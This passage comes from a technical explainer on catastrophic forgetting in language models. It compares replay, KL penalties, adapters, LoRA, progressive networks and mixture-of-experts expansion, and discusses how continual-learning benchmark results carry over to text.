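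A-GEM still has to compute a gradient on old data at every step, but discards it whenever it agrees with the new gradient, whereas experience replay always uses it. On a sequence of photograph-classification tasks with 13 stored images per class, Chaudhry and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 68.5 per cent for experience replay and 63.1 per cent for A-GEM, which had not fully learned the images in its memory. The overfitting that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato feared was therefore a weaker objection than it seemed, at least when the new task resembles the old ones. Later work on language models has combined replay with ways of aligning old and new gradients that need less computation.

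### Old data written by the model

A language model can generate text, so it can produce its own replay data. In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on a sequence of labelled tasks, such as answering questions and classifying the sentiment of reviews. They rewrote every example as a context, a question and an answer. The model learned both to give the answer and to generate the whole example from a special starting token. Before each new task, it generated examples of the earlier tasks, equal in number to a fraction γ of the new dataset, and then trained on both. With γ = 0.2 and 6,920 new film reviews, it would generate 1,384 examples.

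With a single starting token for all tasks, the oldest tasks soon disappear from the generated data. If γ is 0.01, examples of the first task make up about 1 per cent of the data while the model learns the second task, but only 0.01 per cent while it learns the third. Sun and colleagues therefore also tried a separate token for each task. When task t arrives, the number of examples generated for each of the t − 1 earlier tasks is then γ/(t − 1) times the size of the new dataset (*Ask Question First for Enhancing Lifelong Language Learning*, 2022).

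With γ = 0.2 and a shared token, the average score on three small tasks was 79.7 with generated examples and 81.0 with real old ones. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) describes replay of real examples as a strict upper bound on what generated ones can achieve, but a later method contradicts this.

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, worked with models of about 7 billion parameters, again on labelled tasks. They prompt the original base model with two old examples to generate a new one. The latest version of the model then rewrites the answer, so that the replay data preserves what that version has learned since. They group the results by similarity and keep those nearest the centre of each group. On five tasks with Llama 2, the average score was 52.2, against 50.3 for replaying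 a random 10 per cent of the real data and 19.0 for no replay. The method still uses some real data, because its prompts draw on 1 per cent of the old examples.

Raw text has no separate question and answer, so the procedure can be much simpler. Marek and colleagues give a frozen copy of the old model only the marker that begins a document, then sample tokens one at a time from its full probability distribution. This also worked with a chat version of Llama 3.2, which produced the start of a clinical-trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a piece of Python code. LAMOL, by contrast, sampled only from the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which avoids some nonsense but removes rare words from the replay data.

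Over several updates, unprompted sampling could run into LAMOL's problem with the shared token. If an update contains 5 per cent old text, the updated model may learn to begin documents mostly in the style of the new text. At the next update, its samples would then contain little of the original distribution. Marek and colleagues avoided confusion between datasets in their pretrained models by giving each dataset its own starting marker, which brings back a form of task identity. Another solution would be to keep the original model on disk and sample from it as well.

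### Two losses on replayed text

The simplest way to train on replayed text is with the ordinary next-token loss. The alternative is a penalty on the KL divergence between the old model's predictions and the new model's. If π(x) and θ(x) are the probabilities that the old and new models assign to a text x, the divergence is

KL(π ‖ θ) = Σₓ π(x) [log π(x) − log θ(x)] = E[−log θ(x)] − H(π)

The average E is over texts sampled from the old model, and the quantity inside it is the next-token loss summed over each text. Training cannot change H(π), the old model's entropy, so the two losses have the same gradient on average on text that the old model generated.

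They differ in how noisy that gradient is. At the start of an update the old and new models are identical, so the KL gradient is exactly zero. The next-token loss instead uses one sampled token as its target. In the toy model's English context, its gradient for the score of "the" averages zero, but any single sample pushes the model away from predictions that were already right. The variance of this gradient is 0.21, which equals the Fisher information of that score.

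EWC's penalty only approximates this divergence, while a KL penalty on replayed text recomputes it at every step and so stays accurate when the parameters change a lot. The method combines rehearsal, because it trains on old or generated text, with regularisation, because it penalises departures from the old model's outputs. Rolnick and colleagues had already combined the two in game-playing agents by adding a KL penalty on replayed experience. Replay without that penalty still reduced forgetting, but by less.

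Like LwF, the KL penalty requires the old model's predictions, but only on the replayed text. At a replay share of 20 per cent, running the old model raises the total extra computation from 25 to about 33 per cent. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) instead stores a classifier's old outputs with each example. This takes little space with ten classes, but a lot when there is an output for every token in a language model's vocabulary.

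When the replayed text comes from somewhere else, the two losses train the model towards different predictions, even on average. The next-token loss trains it to predict the text itself, while the KL penalty trains it to match the old model's predictions on that text. Marek and colleagues tested this by training the chat version of Llama 3.2 on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They did not have Llama's pretraining data, so they replayed text from the corpus of another model, OLMo 3. With the next-token loss, the model's scores on general-knowledge and science questions fell further than with no replay. With the KL penalty on the same text, there was almost no forgetting. They suggest that the next-token loss had forced the model to learn a second new distribution in addition to Verilog.

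On the real old corpus, the next-token loss has an advantage over the KL penalty because it can keep improving the model's predictions on old text. The KL penalty preserves the old model's mistakes along with its knowledge. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rejected this kind of penalty for GEM because they wanted to let new learning improve performance on old tasks.

### From stored examples to a whole corpus

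Most of these methods assume that a few examples can represent an old task. Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan (2022), in *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners*, kept 1,000 of the 100,000 training examples for each labelled task, and this preserved nearly all of the model's earlier performance. But their model had already learned 50 datasets, so even the first new task was mixed with 50,000 old examples. If training drew on all the examples equally often, old examples made up about a third of the training data, though only 1 per cent of each old task had been kept. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, 1 per cent of the old data would be 100 billion tokens, ten times the size of a 10-billion-token update.

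Jang and colleagues object that a few samples cannot represent all the knowledge in a pretraining corpus. An update of 10 billion new tokens with a replay share of 5 per cent includes about 526 million old tokens, or roughly 526,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. A fact that appears in one document in a million has about a 40 per cent chance of appearing in that sample. If the fact doesn't appear, replay can protect it only indirectly, through the parameters it shares with other text.

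Replayed text needs no stored labels, and storage is no longer the main constraint. At four bytes per token, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens takes up 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* keeps all its earlier training data on disk and loads passages shortly before they are needed. Old passages therefore seldom repeat, so there is little of the overfitting that worried the designers of small buffers. Training on a replayed token still takes as much computation as training on a new one.

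The company that trained a model normally has the training corpus, but most developers of open-weight models do not publish theirs. Outsiders must instead replay a substitute corpus or text generated by the model. The Verilog experiment suggests that with a substitute corpus, the choice of loss can determine whether replay helps or harms.

On labelled tasks, researchers usually treat the result of training on all the data at once as the upper limit for rehearsal. That standard is less suitable for text whose facts change. Jang and colleagues' news corpus, with articles from May 2020 to April 2021, was about 750 times smaller than C4, the April 2019 web collection on which their model was originally trained. If a developer shuffled the two together, nearly all the pages would date from before Boris Johnson replaced Theresa May as Britain's prime minister, and the model might still say that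 May holds the office.

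## Parameter expansion: adding new weights for new data

Regularisation and rehearsal try to limit the damage from changing old weights. Parameter expansion instead gives the new data weights of its own.

### A new column for each task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, trained a complete new network, or column, for every task. After the first task they froze the first column. The second column started from random weights and took input from both. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations of layer i in the first and second columns, then

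bᵢ = f(W bᵢ₋₁ + U aᵢ₋₁)

W is the new column's own weight matrix, U contains the sideways connections from the old column, and f sets negative values to zero. Training changes only W and U. Each later column has sideways connections from all the earlier ones.

The old column's weights don't change, and no connection runs from the new column back into it, so it gives exactly the same output for the same input as before. This design therefore guarantees zero forgetting, which neither EWC nor replay does while a model is still learning.

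The sideways connections let a new column reuse old features. Rusu and colleagues tested this on 12 Atari games. Progressive networks did better than a network trained on the new game alone on eight games, and networks fine-tuned from an earlier game did better than it on five.

The drawback is that the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of columns. If every layer has n units, a layer in column k needs one n × n matrix of its own and k − 1 more for the sideways connections, so K columns have about K(K + 1)/2 times as many parameters as one. If a model with 7 billion parameters gained a column every month, after a year it would have 13 columns and about 640 billion parameters. Rusu and colleagues used at most four columns. They found that the network used only part of each new column, and less of it as columns accumulated, so they suggested pruning. Li and Hoiem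 also objected that the new weights start from scratch, so with little new data this approach can do worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Growing only where necessary

In *Lifelong Learning with Dynamically Expandable Networks*, Yoon, Yang and colleagues (2017) objected that adding the same number of units for every task ignores how difficult the task is. Their method first tries to reuse the existing network. A sparsity penalty leaves each unit with few connections, so the program can trace which units affect the new task's output and retrain only those. If the loss is still above a threshold, the program adds units to every layer, and a further penalty removes the unnecessary ones. If an old unit's incoming weights have then moved too far, the program splits the unit into two copies and trains again, so that the old and new tasks can use different features.

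Each added unit has a timestamp, and when the network performs a task, it ignores units added for later tasks. Old units can still change during retraining, so the method does not guarantee zero forgetting. On three image datasets, it performed roughly as well as separate networks for each task, using 12 to 60 per cent as many parameters.

*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) kept the network the same size and reserved part of it for each task. After training an image classifier, Mallya and Lazebnik set the smallest 50 or 75 per cent of the weights in each layer to zero and retrained the rest to recover most of the lost accuracy. They then froze the retrained weights and trained the freed ones on the next task, which could also use the frozen weights. Pruning the newly trained weights made room for another task. If pruning frees 75 per cent of the weights trained for each task, the first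 four tasks take up 25, 19, 14 and 11 per cent of the network, leaving 32 per cent free.

A mask records which task first used each weight. For four tasks this takes two bits per weight, or about 34 megabytes for the 537-megabyte network. To perform an old task, the program switches off all weights introduced later, which restores the old network exactly. The only loss of accuracy comes from the initial pruning. Pruning 75 per cent of the weights raised the error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, from 28.4 to 30.9 per cent, and adding three more tasks did not raise it further. The loss could be larger in a language model with little spare capacity.

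### Adapters

Adding a full column for every update would be impractical for a large language model. Most later methods add a much smaller module to a single frozen model.

*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019) inserts small trainable networks, or adapters, into the model's layers. An adapter computes

x + W_up f(W_down x)

W_down reduces an input of width d to a bottleneck of width m, and W_up restores the original width. The separate term x is a skip connection, which carries the input past the adapter unchanged. With d = 4,096 and m = 64, the two matrices have 524,288 weights. A language model consists of a stack of transformer blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward network. Two adapters in each of 32 blocks add about 34 million weights, or 0.5 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model.

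*K-Adapter* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) placed larger adapters beside a version of RoBERTa with 24 layers and 355 million parameters. Each adapter has 42 million parameters, divided among three parts connected to RoBERTa at layers 0, 11 and 23. Each part contains two transformer layers of width 768 between a pair of projections. The adapter takes RoBERTa's activations as input but sends nothing back into the model, much like a new column in a progressive network. A task-specific layer then takes the concatenated outputs of RoBERTa and the adapters as input.

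They trained one adapter to classify relations between entities and another to predict grammatical dependencies, both using labelled data. To apply the idea to unlabelled news, Jang and colleagues replaced the adapter's parts with ordinary transformer layers of about 13 million parameters each.

### LoRA on one matrix

Adapters slow the model down because they add steps that must run one after another. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-2 with adapters took 21 to 30 per cent longer to process short inputs one at a time, but only 2 to 3 per cent longer on large batches. The paper's alternative, low-rank adaptation, trains a correction to an existing weight matrix.

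A matrix W₀ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. LoRA at rank 16 freezes them and trains two thin matrices, B with shape 4,096 × 16 and A with shape 16 × 4,096. The layer's output becomes

W₀x + (α/r) BAx

where r is the rank and α is a constant that scales the correction. A and B have 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.78 per cent of the original matrix. The product BA has as many entries as W₀, but it first reduces the input to 16 numbers and builds the whole correction from them.

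A starts at random values and B at zero, so the correction initially leaves the model's output unchanged. If both started at zero, their gradients would also be zero and training could never change them.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of weights LoRA trains for any matrix as r(n_in + n_out), where r is the rank and n_in and n_out are the matrix's input and output widths. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 2,048 would train as many weights as the matrix contains. At rank 4,096 it could represent any change to the matrix, but would train twice as many weights.

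Training the full matrix with Adam at 16 bytes per weight takes 268 megabytes of memory. With LoRA, the frozen matrix takes 34 megabytes at 16 bits and the trained correction takes 2 megabytes. Hu and colleagues argued that adapting a model requires only a low-rank change, and found that a rank of one or two could be enough. They tested this on particular tasks, and a new language or a large body of facts may need a much higher rank.

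### A second encoder or more blocks

Jang and colleagues also added a second, smaller encoder to T5, a model in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. They froze the original encoder and trained the new one beside it, starting from random weights. A projection matches the width of the new encoder's output to that of the original, and the model adds the two outputs. The second encoder increased the model from 737 million to 773 million parameters. Each further update adds another 36 million, so 12 updates would add 432 million.

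*LLaMA Pro* (2024) instead makes a model deeper by duplicating some of its blocks. The original model, LLaMA2-7B, has 32 blocks of about 202 million parameters each. The method divides them into eight groups of four and inserts a copy of each group's last block directly after it. The expanded model has 40 blocks and 8.3 billion parameters, and takes about a quarter more computation per token.

A transformer block adds the outputs of its attention layer and feed-forward network to its input. In each copied block, the method sets the final matrix of each part to zero, so the block initially passes its input through unchanged. The other matrices keep their copied values, so the zeroed ones receive a gradient and can learn. The method then trains only the eight new blocks on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics.

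### New experts and their router

In a mixture-of-experts model, each block has several feed-forward networks, or experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A developer can add an expert for new data and freeze the old ones. An expert the size of LLaMA2-7B's feed-forward network would have three matrices of 4,096 by 11,008 weights, or about 135 million parameters in total. Adding one to each of 32 blocks would add about 4.3 billion parameters. The router needs only one more row of 4,096 weights in each block. If the router selects the same number of experts per token as before, the model needs more memory but hardly any more computation.

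Freezing the old experts doesn't guarantee that the router will give them the same weights on old text. Suppose the router gives two old experts scores of 2 and 1 for an English token. A softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a new expert receives a score of 0, the weights become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output changes even though the old experts and their scores stay the same. A router that uses only the two highest-scoring experts avoids this until the new expert outscores one of the old ones.

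The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a method that trains specialised experts for successive data distributions. It also notes that developers still rarely use parameter expansion in continual pretraining, because adding new modules and training them on very large corpora is expensive.

### Who supplies the task identity?

The guarantee of zero forgetting depends on switching the new weights off for old inputs. Rusu and colleagues acknowledge that someone must supply a task label to select the right column. PackNet needs the same label to choose a mask. Labels are easy to supply when each task is a separate video game, but a passage of text seldom comes with one.

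*Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning* (Coleman, Quarantiello and colleagues, 2025) separates continual-learning settings partly by whether the task label is available at test time. In task-incremental learning, every input comes with the label. In domain-incremental learning, there is no label, and the inputs change while the possible answers stay the same. Updating a language model is closer to domain-incremental learning, because the model predicts tokens from the same vocabulary throughout.

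Sometimes the application supplies the label. A law publisher could switch on a legal module for every query in its research product, and language-detection software could select a German module. Mixed inputs, such as an English question about a German contract, are harder to label. Labelling by date is harder still, because a question such as "Which club does Ronaldo play for?" looks the same before and after his transfer. If the system classifies it as old text and switches the new module off, the frozen model will still answer Juventus.

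### When there is no label

The toy model from the first section shows the drawbacks of the options. Suppose a developer freezes the model's output weights and stores the change from the two German training steps as a separate module.

| Use of the German module | German loss | English loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always off | 2.30 | 0.36 |
| Always on, or merged into the old weights | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Router correct for 90% of contexts in each language | 0.75 | 0.38 |
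| Correct label for every context | 0.58 | 0.36 |

If the module is always on, the guarantee no longer holds, because the model computes a different function even though the old weights are intact. *LLaMA Pro* leaves its new blocks on for all text. After training, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, fell from 78.6 to 77.9, while its score on MMLU rose from 46.9 to 47.9. Both changes are small, but they show that freezing the original blocks did not keep the model's answers the same.

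A learned router keeps the guarantee only for inputs on which it switches the new module off completely. It also has to learn to recognise old text. A router trained only on German gets no penalty for sending English to the German module, so it needs some English examples, which brings back a form of rehearsal. Chen and colleagues point out that routing is harder to calibrate in continual pretraining because the text has no explicit task boundaries. Later training can also change how the router routes old text, even if every expert stays frozen.

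Merging adds the correction to the original matrix, giving W = W₀ + (α/r)BA. This removes LoRA's extra computation but makes the correction active on every input, so the model can't easily process a batch whose inputs need different modules. A developer who keeps A and B can subtract their scaled product to recover W₀. This restores the guarantee, provided someone knows when to do it. Keeping the corrections separate takes little storage. For GPT-3, which takes up 350 gigabytes, Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 small LoRA modules would bring the total to about 354 gigabytes.

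Repeated merging also weakens the restriction on rank. If a developer merges a rank-16 correction every month before training the next, the total change can reach rank 192 after a year. Nothing in this procedure prevents December's correction from damaging what the model learned from January's data.

### Adding, freezing and restricting rank

LoRA adds parameters, freezes the old ones and restricts the rank of the change, so it is easy to credit one of these with the effect of another. Adding parameters gives the model more capacity. Freezing preserves the old weights, but the old outputs can still change if the new parameters affect them. Restricting the rank limits how many independent directions the change can take, but it doesn't limit the size of the change or prevent it from affecting the model's outputs on old text.

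In the toy model, both German steps changed the output weights by multiples of the same context vector, so their combined change has rank one. A rank-one LoRA update could represent this change exactly, yet the change raised the English loss by 0.27 nats. A low-rank change leaves a layer's output unchanged only for inputs x where Ax is zero, and ordinary training does not push A to make Ax zero for old text. Coleman and colleagues also warn that models still forget when they learn one task after another using methods that train few parameters.

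| Method | Adds parameters | Freezes old weights | Restricts rank | Zero forgetting with a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dynamically expandable networks | When needed | Partly | No | No |
| PackNet | No, only masks | Yes, after pruning | No | Yes, after the initial pruning loss |
| LoRA, kept separate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LoRA, merged | No | Only during training | Yes | No, unless the merge is undone |
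| Duplicated blocks, always on | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The term "adapter" can add to the confusion because it does not always refer to added parameters. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library, uses it for methods that train a small set of parameters, whether new or part of the original model. Training only a model's top layers would therefore fit this definition.

Freezing may also last for only one stage of training. After training the new blocks, *LLaMA Pro* fine-tunes all 40 blocks, including the original 32, on instructions. In their T5 experiments, Jang and colleagues froze only the encoder and kept training the decoder, because this gave a better balance between learning and forgetting. Their LoRA version trained 403 million of its 738 million parameters, of which only about 1 million belonged to LoRA. Any forgetting in that model could come from changes to the old decoder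 as well as from the added weights.

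## What the families achieve on labelled tasks, and what text takes away

Most of the evidence for regularisation, rehearsal and parameter expansion comes from image classifiers trained on one labelled task after another. The results depend heavily on whether the network is given each image's task identity at test time.

### Task-, domain- and class-incremental learning

*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three set-ups and illustrates them with Split MNIST, which divides pictures of the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Suppose one task contains the digits 2 and 3, and the network has to classify a picture of a 2.

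| Set-up | What the network receives | What it has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The picture and the task label | Is this a 2 or a 3? |
| Domain-incremental | The picture only | Is this the first or the second digit of its pair? |
| Class-incremental | The picture only | Which of the ten digits is this? |

Let x be the picture, c the task and y the answer within the task. Task-incremental learning maps (x, c) to y, domain-incremental learning maps x to y, and class-incremental learning maps x to both c and y. The network has to work out which task it faces in class-incremental learning, because each task brings new answers, but not in domain-incremental learning, where every task shares the same answers.

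### How each family scores

Van de Ven and colleagues tested representative methods on Split MNIST and on Split CIFAR-100, which has ten tasks, each with ten classes of small colour photographs. The table gives each method's percentage accuracy on all ten Split CIFAR-100 tasks after training on the last one.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
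| Plain training on each task in turn | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| LwF | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Experience replay | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| A-GEM | 73.3 | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| A separate small network for each task | 76.8 | – | – |
| Joint training on all tasks | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

Every method scores well when task labels are available. With those labels, a developer could also divide the parameters among ten small networks, one per task. These networks cannot forget anything, and they beat every other method in the table except LwF and joint training. A high task-incremental score is therefore weak evidence that a method can protect shared parameters.

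In class-incremental learning, EWC and synaptic intelligence did barely better than plain training. A network that can classify only the last ten of 100 classes cannot score above 10 per cent. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that these two penalty methods fail because the network is never trained on classes from different tasks together. It can learn to tell the digit 0 from 1, and then 2 from 3, without learning to tell 1 from 2. Replay lets the network learn that distinction by putting pictures of both digits in the same batch.

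The domain-incremental column shows the setting closest to updating a language model. In that setting, EWC closed 11 per cent of the gap between plain and joint training, and experience replay closed 72 per cent. The replay buffer held 100 of the 500 training images in each class, a far larger share than a language model's developer would normally replay. On Split MNIST, however, replay closed 87 per cent of the gap with a buffer holding less than 2 per cent of the images, while EWC closed 8 per cent.

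Generated replay with a separate image generator raised domain-incremental accuracy from 60 to 96 per cent on the digits of Split MNIST, but only from 18.4 to 20.5 per cent on the photographs of Split CIFAR-100, because the generator could not reproduce such complex images well. A language model is less likely to have this problem, since it was trained to generate text.

The penalties do much better on an older benchmark, Permuted MNIST, in which each of ten tasks shuffles the pixels of every digit in its own fixed way. In the domain-incremental version reported in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (Van de Ven and Tolias, 2019), plain training scored 78.5 per cent, EWC 94.3 and joint training 97.6, so EWC closed 83 per cent of the gap between plain and joint training. LwF scored 72.6, worse than plain training. It compares the old and new networks on the new images, which look nothing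 like the earlier ones once the pixels are shuffled. On Split MNIST, where new digits look somewhat like old ones, LwF did better than EWC.

How well a penalty works therefore depends on the kind of shift, even within one set-up. Researchers now seldom use Permuted MNIST because it is artificial, and no realistic change in text resembles shuffled pixels. LwF should handle a new month of web pages more easily than a new language.

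These comparisons test parameter expansion almost only with task labels. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) collected results for a task-incremental sequence made from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. PackNet scored 56.0 per cent, the best of the methods that stored no images, compared with 49.0 for the best penalty method and 45.1 for EWC. On a CIFAR-100 sequence in which training used each new image only once, progressive networks scored 59.2 per cent, well above plain training at 42.9 but below experience replay at 68.5.

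### A baseline that discards the old network

Prabhu and colleagues doubted that such benchmarks measure continual learning. Their method, GDumb, fills a buffer with roughly equal numbers of images from each class. At test time it trains a network from scratch on the buffer alone, without using anything an earlier network learned.

GDumb scored 61.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, with a buffer of 1,000 images. The best rival scored 49.3 and ordinary experience replay 41.3. GDumb made many passes over its buffer, whereas ordinary experience replay could reuse an image only if it was in the buffer. On a sequence of 20 CIFAR-100 tasks that allowed repeated passes over each task's data, GDumb's final accuracy was only 24.1 per cent, against 42.9 and 46.9 for two methods that combine replay with an output penalty. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually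 Learned Representations* (2024) found that random features computed from raw pixels beat the features that networks had learned from a stream.

If discarding the network lowers the score so little, the benchmark barely measures how well a method preserves what the network has learned. Nearly all of a language model's value lies in its existing parameters. A new model trained from scratch on a 10-billion-token sample would be far worse than one pretrained on 10 trillion tokens. Tests that begin with a pretrained network are therefore a better guide for language models.

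### Starting from a pretrained model

Pretraining can change how the methods rank. Smith, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers on ten class-incremental CIFAR-100 tasks without replay. They combined an output penalty like LwF's with either EWC or the plain L2 penalty.

| Penalties | Accuracy from random parameters | Accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet |
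|---|---|---|
| Output penalty only | 25.2% | 26.6% |
| Output penalty and EWC | 22.7% | 31.1% |
| Output penalty and L2 | 21.6% | 35.6% |

When training started from random parameters, both parameter penalties reduced forgetting but left the network too rigid to learn new classes well. A pretrained network already had useful features and needed to change less. Pretraining improved results by helping the network learn the new tasks better, while forgetting stayed about the same.

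L2's advantage was larger on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, cartoons and other unusual pictures of familiar objects. When Smith and colleagues trained only the attention matrices of a pretrained transformer, L2 scored 76.1 per cent, EWC 64.7 and joint training 77.1. But L2 kept the network near its pretrained parameters from the first task, whereas EWC applied its penalty only from the second, after estimating each parameter's importance on the first. The result is therefore better evidence for protecting the pretrained model than for ignoring importances. With a language model, a developer can avoid this handicap by estimating importances on a substitute corpus before the first update.

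The most encouraging result for text on labelled tasks comes from an instruction-tuning study by Scialom and colleagues. They taught T0, a model trained on instructions and answers, eight more tasks in sequence, such as simplifying sentences and writing haiku. They compared its final scores with an upper bound, the model's score after fine-tuning on each task alone. With 1 per cent of each earlier task's data in the buffer, the 3-billion-parameter version reached 98.0 per cent of the upper bound and the 11-billion-parameter version reached 99.8 per cent.

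Replay also protected abilities that it did not directly rehearse. On 12 datasets that were in neither the training data nor the buffer, the larger model's average accuracy fell only from 65.6 to 64.4 per cent. When the team taught the smaller model a single new task without replay, its performance on these datasets collapsed, but a buffer of 0.25 per cent was enough to keep it almost stable. LAMOL's generated examples worked much worse than real ones. After all eight tasks, the smaller model's score on its original training datasets had fallen from 49.8 to 32.6 with LAMOL and to 47.9 with replay of real examples.

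Scialom and colleagues attribute this stability to pretraining, because T5 models without T0's instruction training, including a much smaller one, also kept most of what they learned. They also cite the poor results of a model with random initial parameters, but this evidence is weaker because that model had barely learned the tasks and so had little to forget. The tasks were also unusually easy to keep apart. A request that begins "Write a haiku about" identifies the task, and nothing in the haiku data contradicts the data on simplifying sentences.

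### What changes when the stream is text

**No clear boundaries.** Pages about Covid-19 appeared among recipes and football reports in early 2020 and became more common over several months, so no single date separated the old task from the new one. Van de Ven and Tolias restricted their original set-ups to streams with clear boundaries. The 2022 version allows each batch to mix distributions, drawing examples from distribution D_c with probability p_c(t) at time t. For the Covid pages, p_c might be 1 per cent in February and 10 per cent in April. Developers can still anchor a penalty to a calendar date, and rehearsal needs no boundary. In the GDumb comparisons, one method that selects replay examples without using boundaries scored 28.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 with sharp boundaries and 29.6 per cent in a separate test with blurred ones. Gradual change can also help retention, since training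 on April's recipes still rehearses what the model learned from January's.

**No task identity at test time.** "The president said yesterday that" could begin an article from any year, and no task label comes with it to identify the period. The model must map x alone to y, so the task-incremental scores, which assume a label, no longer apply. The missing label hurts parameter expansion most, because that family's guarantee of zero forgetting depends on it.

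A small rehearsal buffer can't cover an old "task" as broad as a general body of text. A thousand images can show each of the ten digits 100 times, but a thousand articles from an encyclopedia of a million would leave out 99.9 per cent of its subjects. The T0 result suggests that a small buffer may protect general skills beyond the examples it holds, but it is much weaker evidence that the buffer would protect isolated facts.

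**Old text that contradicts new text.** Joint training is no longer the ideal for text, because facts change, whereas a picture of a 2 is always a 2. Reference books printed before August 2006 list nine planets in the solar system, and later ones list eight. If a combined corpus contains "nine" 90 times and "eight" 10 times in otherwise identical contexts, the loss is lowest when the model gives "nine" a probability of 0.9. Joint training would then produce the outdated answer, and replaying the older books could hold back an update that teaches the new one. *Lifelong Representations* (Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning from unlabelled images, reports the same weakness in that field's current methods, which treat all past knowledge as equally important and cannot identify what is obsolete.

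The tasks in Permuted MNIST are all the same size, so in their generated-replay experiments van de Ven and Tolias could give the loss on the Nth task a weight of 1/N, or 10 per cent for the tenth. When the old corpus is hundreds of times larger than the new one, weighting text by quantity in the same way would give the new text almost no influence, so developers have to choose the replay share deliberately.

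**No single test covers everything the model knew before.** A few thousand test images can show how well a network still reads every digit, but no comparable test covers a language model's knowledge of chemistry, contract law, Welsh and Python. If Welsh makes up 0.01 per cent of the evaluation text and its loss rises by 2 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.0002 nats. The model could lose most of its Welsh without any visible change in the overall score. Prabhu and colleagues point out that standard measures of forgetting assume separate tasks and stop working when the boundaries between tasks blur.

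### What text makes easier

A language model predicts old and new text with the same loss and the same vocabulary. A new month of web pages adds no output classes, and even a new name usually consists of tokens that the model already has. This largely removes the problem that made EWC and synaptic intelligence fail in class-incremental learning, where the network had to choose between classes that had never appeared together in training. Their near-total failure there is therefore a poor reason to reject penalties for language models. The domain-incremental results are a fairer baseline, though the share of the gap closed ranges from 8 to 83 per cent.

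A change of language partly recreates the new-class problem, because training on German lowers the scores of English words, much as training on pictures of cows lowers a classifier's scores for cats. Smith and colleagues reduced this effect in their classifiers by replacing the softmax loss with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. This is harder to do in a language model, which still needs probabilities that sum to 1 across its vocabulary. Replaying some English text restores the missing comparisons, in which English words should score higher than German ones.

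### Do self-supervised learners forget less?

Language models may also benefit from learning without human labels. Self-supervised image models learn this way too, often by producing similar features for two altered versions of the same picture. Hu, Yan and colleagues (*How Well Does Self-Supervised Pre-Training Perform with Streaming Data?*, 2021) divided ImageNet into four parts and trained supervised and self-supervised networks on them in turn. They measured backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier parts after training on later ones. To compare the two kinds of network fairly, they classified each image by its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space.

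| How the four parts differ | Backward transfer, supervised | Backward transfer, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples of the same classes | −9.5 points | +3.6 points |
| Different classes, divided at random | −20.6 points | −5.2 points |
| Different classes, as dissimilar as possible | −40.4 points | −13.2 points |

The self-supervised networks forgot much less, but their forgetting still grew with the size of the shift. On the most dissimilar sequence, their average accuracy on 12 other image datasets was 4.6 points below joint training. An EWC-like penalty that estimates parameter importance without labels reduced this gap to 3.2 points, and adding replay of 10 per cent of the old images reduced it to 2.1.

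In *Representational Continuity for Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Madaan, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found the same advantage on three smaller datasets with two other self-supervised losses. Self-supervised training with no method against forgetting sometimes beat even supervised training that used one.

One explanation is that a supervised classifier discards details that its current labels do not require, while a self-supervised network keeps more general features. Another is that self-supervised training finds flatter minima, where the same change in parameters does less damage. Hu, Yan and colleagues tested the second explanation by looking for the most harmful change no larger than a tenth of the parameters' overall size. With classes divided at random, it reduced the supervised network's accuracy by 21 per cent of its original value and the self-supervised network's by 8 per cent.

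Labels may not be the cause, however. When *Revisiting Supervision for Continual Representation Learning* (2023) added a small extra network to the end of a supervised model, supervised training on a sequence of tasks produced better features than self-supervised training did.

The evidence is also hard to apply to language models. Next-token prediction needs no human labels, but it uses the same softmax and cross-entropy loss as a supervised classifier. The image studies also measure a network's features, by nearest neighbours or by fitting a new classifier to them. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) shows that useful features can survive even when a network's accuracy on an old task falls. But a language model's answers come directly from its own output layer, so surviving features are little help to its users. Self-supervised training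 didn't prevent severe forgetting when Ibrahim and colleagues updated their English model on German.

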